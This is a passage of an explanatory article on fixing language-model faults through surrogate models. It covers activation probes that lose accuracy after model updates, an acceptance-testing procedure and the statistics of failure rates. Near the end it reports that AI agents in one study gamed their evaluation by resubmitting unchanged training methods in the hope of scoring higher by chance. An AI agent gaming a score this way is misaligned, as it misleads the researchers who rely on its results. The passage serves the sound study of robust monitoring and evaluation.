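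If the right edit in the right place still leaves some of the fault, the cause may be the unmodelled remainder.

### When the original has changed

Companies often fine-tune or compress a model after releasing it, and a surrogate built for the old version may not match the new one. Duan (2026) measured a closely related problem in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* He trained probes to detect conditions such as harmful requests or personal information in the activations of two language models, then updated the models without changing the probes.

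The probes' accuracy is given as *AUC*, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

| Update to the model | Tests where AUC fell by 0.05 or more | Tests where AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA adapter, kept separate | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA adapter, merged into the weights | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| LoRA adapter trained on a 4-bit model | 53.75% | 13.75% |

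The last row covers only one adapter, trained for safety, while the two rows above it average three adapters, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But the contrast with quantisation is large in both models. The fall in AUC also depends on what the probe detects. Across all updates, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57.1% of tests for personal information but only 7.9% of tests for refusals.

Like a probe, a steering direction or a map between two models depends on where the original stores information, so it could also go out of date if that changes. The repair itself can cause this problem. Carrying back a weight change alters the original much as fine-tuning does, so a map that worked for the first repair may be wrong for a second.

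The information usually survived the update. When Duan trained new probes on the updated activations, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. An easier remedy was to run the old and new versions on the same unlabelled inputs and fit a linear map from the new activations to the old ones. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, although a case only had to regain half of the loss or reach an AUC above 0.70 to count as repaired. Maps fitted to shuffled pairs made the probes worse.

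Duan tested only probes, but an engineer might update a steering direction in a similar way. This would require a map from the old activations to the new ones and a copy of the old model.

Another option is to design probes that depend less on exact activations. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning a Qwen model on 256 examples lowered the performance of standard probes by 8.1 points. Probes based on a common set of reference points lost 0.1 to 1.2 points on average across the updates tested. A variant with local reference points did worse than standard probes on the same model.

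To catch a stale surrogate, the engineer can save a fixed set of inputs and both models' responses, then rerun the original on those inputs after every update. If fidelity drops, the surrogate needs refitting before the next repair. With a closed model, the engineer should also repeat this check regularly, because the provider may change the model without announcing it.

### An acceptance procedure

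The surrogate's results can help an engineer choose a fix, but only tests of the repaired original can show that it worked. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Decide what counts as a failure, the lowest acceptable transfer rate and the highest acceptable side-effect rate before seeing any results.
2. Set aside test inputs. Use other inputs to choose the layer, the strength and every other setting.
3. Prepare four versions of the original. Leave one untouched, give one the carried-back fix, give one a direct fix of equal cost, and give one a random or shuffled change of equal size.
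4. Test all four on inputs that trigger the fault, on new kinds of input, on harmless inputs that resemble the faulty ones, and on unrelated inputs.
5. Try to bring the fault back by rewording requests and continuing the conversation. If other people can fine-tune the model, try that too.
6. Accept the repair only if it meets the limits from step 1, and repeat the tests after every update.

The cost of the carried-back fix should include building the surrogate and fitting any maps. Otherwise the direct fix gets an unfairly small budget.

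In an invented example, an engineer tests a chatbot with 500 requests for private addresses and 2,000 permissible requests.

| Version of the original | Addresses given out | Permissible requests answered wrongly because of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 200 | – |
| Random change | 170 | 80 |
| Direct fix | 60 | 40 |
| Carried-back fix | 75 | 44 |

The carried-back fix prevented 125 of the 200 leaks, a transfer rate of 62.5%, and had a side-effect rate of 2.2%. But the random change prevented 30 leaks, so only about 95 of the 125 can be credited to the content of the fix. The direct fix did slightly better on both measures, although a difference of 15 leaks could be due to chance. An engineer who can repair this chatbot directly has no reason to use the surrogate. If the engineer had decided in advance to allow no more than 10 leaks, none of the four versions would have passed.

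The random change matters because disturbing a model can suppress a behaviour without targeting it. In *PRISM*, a shuffled direction produced about half of the carried direction's effect on Llama. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), which studied AI agents that asked for human input when they should have acted, is a good example of keeping development and testing separate. The researchers chose the layer and strength of a steering direction on training cases, then tested the direction once on new cases. Random directions at the standard strength changed at most 1 decision in 74. The researchers used a higher strength for some results but did not test random directions at that strength, so those results lack a matching control.

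A side-effect limit can miss real damage if the test is small. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, rejected a training method if the new model's 95% confidence interval on any of three general tests was entirely below the old model's. Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on a test with 200 questions. The new interval runs from about 69% to 81%, which overlaps the old one, so the method passes. With fewer questions, larger drops would pass. A safer rule requires evidence that the drop is smaller than the agreed limit, so that a small test leads to more testing instead of acceptance.

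### How many tests are enough

Suppose the repaired original shows no failures in 300 independent trials. If its true failure rate were 1%, the probability of this result would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 5%. The engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, after n trials without a failure, the upper limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit from about 1% to 1.6%.

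Even a low limit on the failure rate may be too high for a system with many users. A rate just under 1% would mean almost 1,000 failures in 100,000 relevant requests.

The trials also have to be independent. Ten answers to each of 30 prompts are not equivalent to one answer to each of 300 prompts. If the model either always fails or never fails on a given prompt, the engineer has effectively run only 30 trials, and the upper limit is about 9.5%.

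The result applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. If all 300 requests were in English, the test gives no limit for Spanish requests. It also gives no limit for people who search for requests that break the repair, since they don't choose their requests at random.

Finally, the calculation holds only if the engineer tests one finished repair. A repair with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing 300 trials without a failure. If the engineer tests 20 such repairs, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. This risk is particularly relevant to surrogates, because engineers use them partly to make it easier to try many candidate fixes. The engineer should choose one candidate before running the final test.

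Chen, Wen and Kirchner encountered this problem with AI agents that designed and tested training methods. They flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a higher score by chance. They also warn that the best of roughly 150 methods tends to look better than it is.

### Use on deployed models

Work by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, two of whom are at Anthropic, partly resembles repair through a surrogate. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception and flattery, in open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt took around 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The researchers then used the best methods to train models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, sometimes from another family, and the improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen.

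They carried over a training method instead of a set of weights or a steering direction, so they didn't need to translate anything between the models. But they had to train each larger model, which gives up much of the saving a surrogate can offer. The larger models, such as the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, were publicly available, but the retrained versions were experimental.

Another experiment came closer to a real product but did not use a surrogate. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best attempt closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released model. The researchers measured this with Petri, an automated audit that puts a model in situations designed to provoke bad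 behaviour. They also used Petri to choose the best attempt, so 65% is probably somewhat too high.

The agent worked directly on the early version of Opus and produced an experimental model, not the one Anthropic released. Liu and colleagues applied a surrogate's correction to GPT-3.5, which was already in public use, but only to answer test questions. Neither case documents a fix that someone developed on a surrogate, carried back to a deployed model and kept in use, so it remains unclear from these cases whether any company has repaired a product this way.
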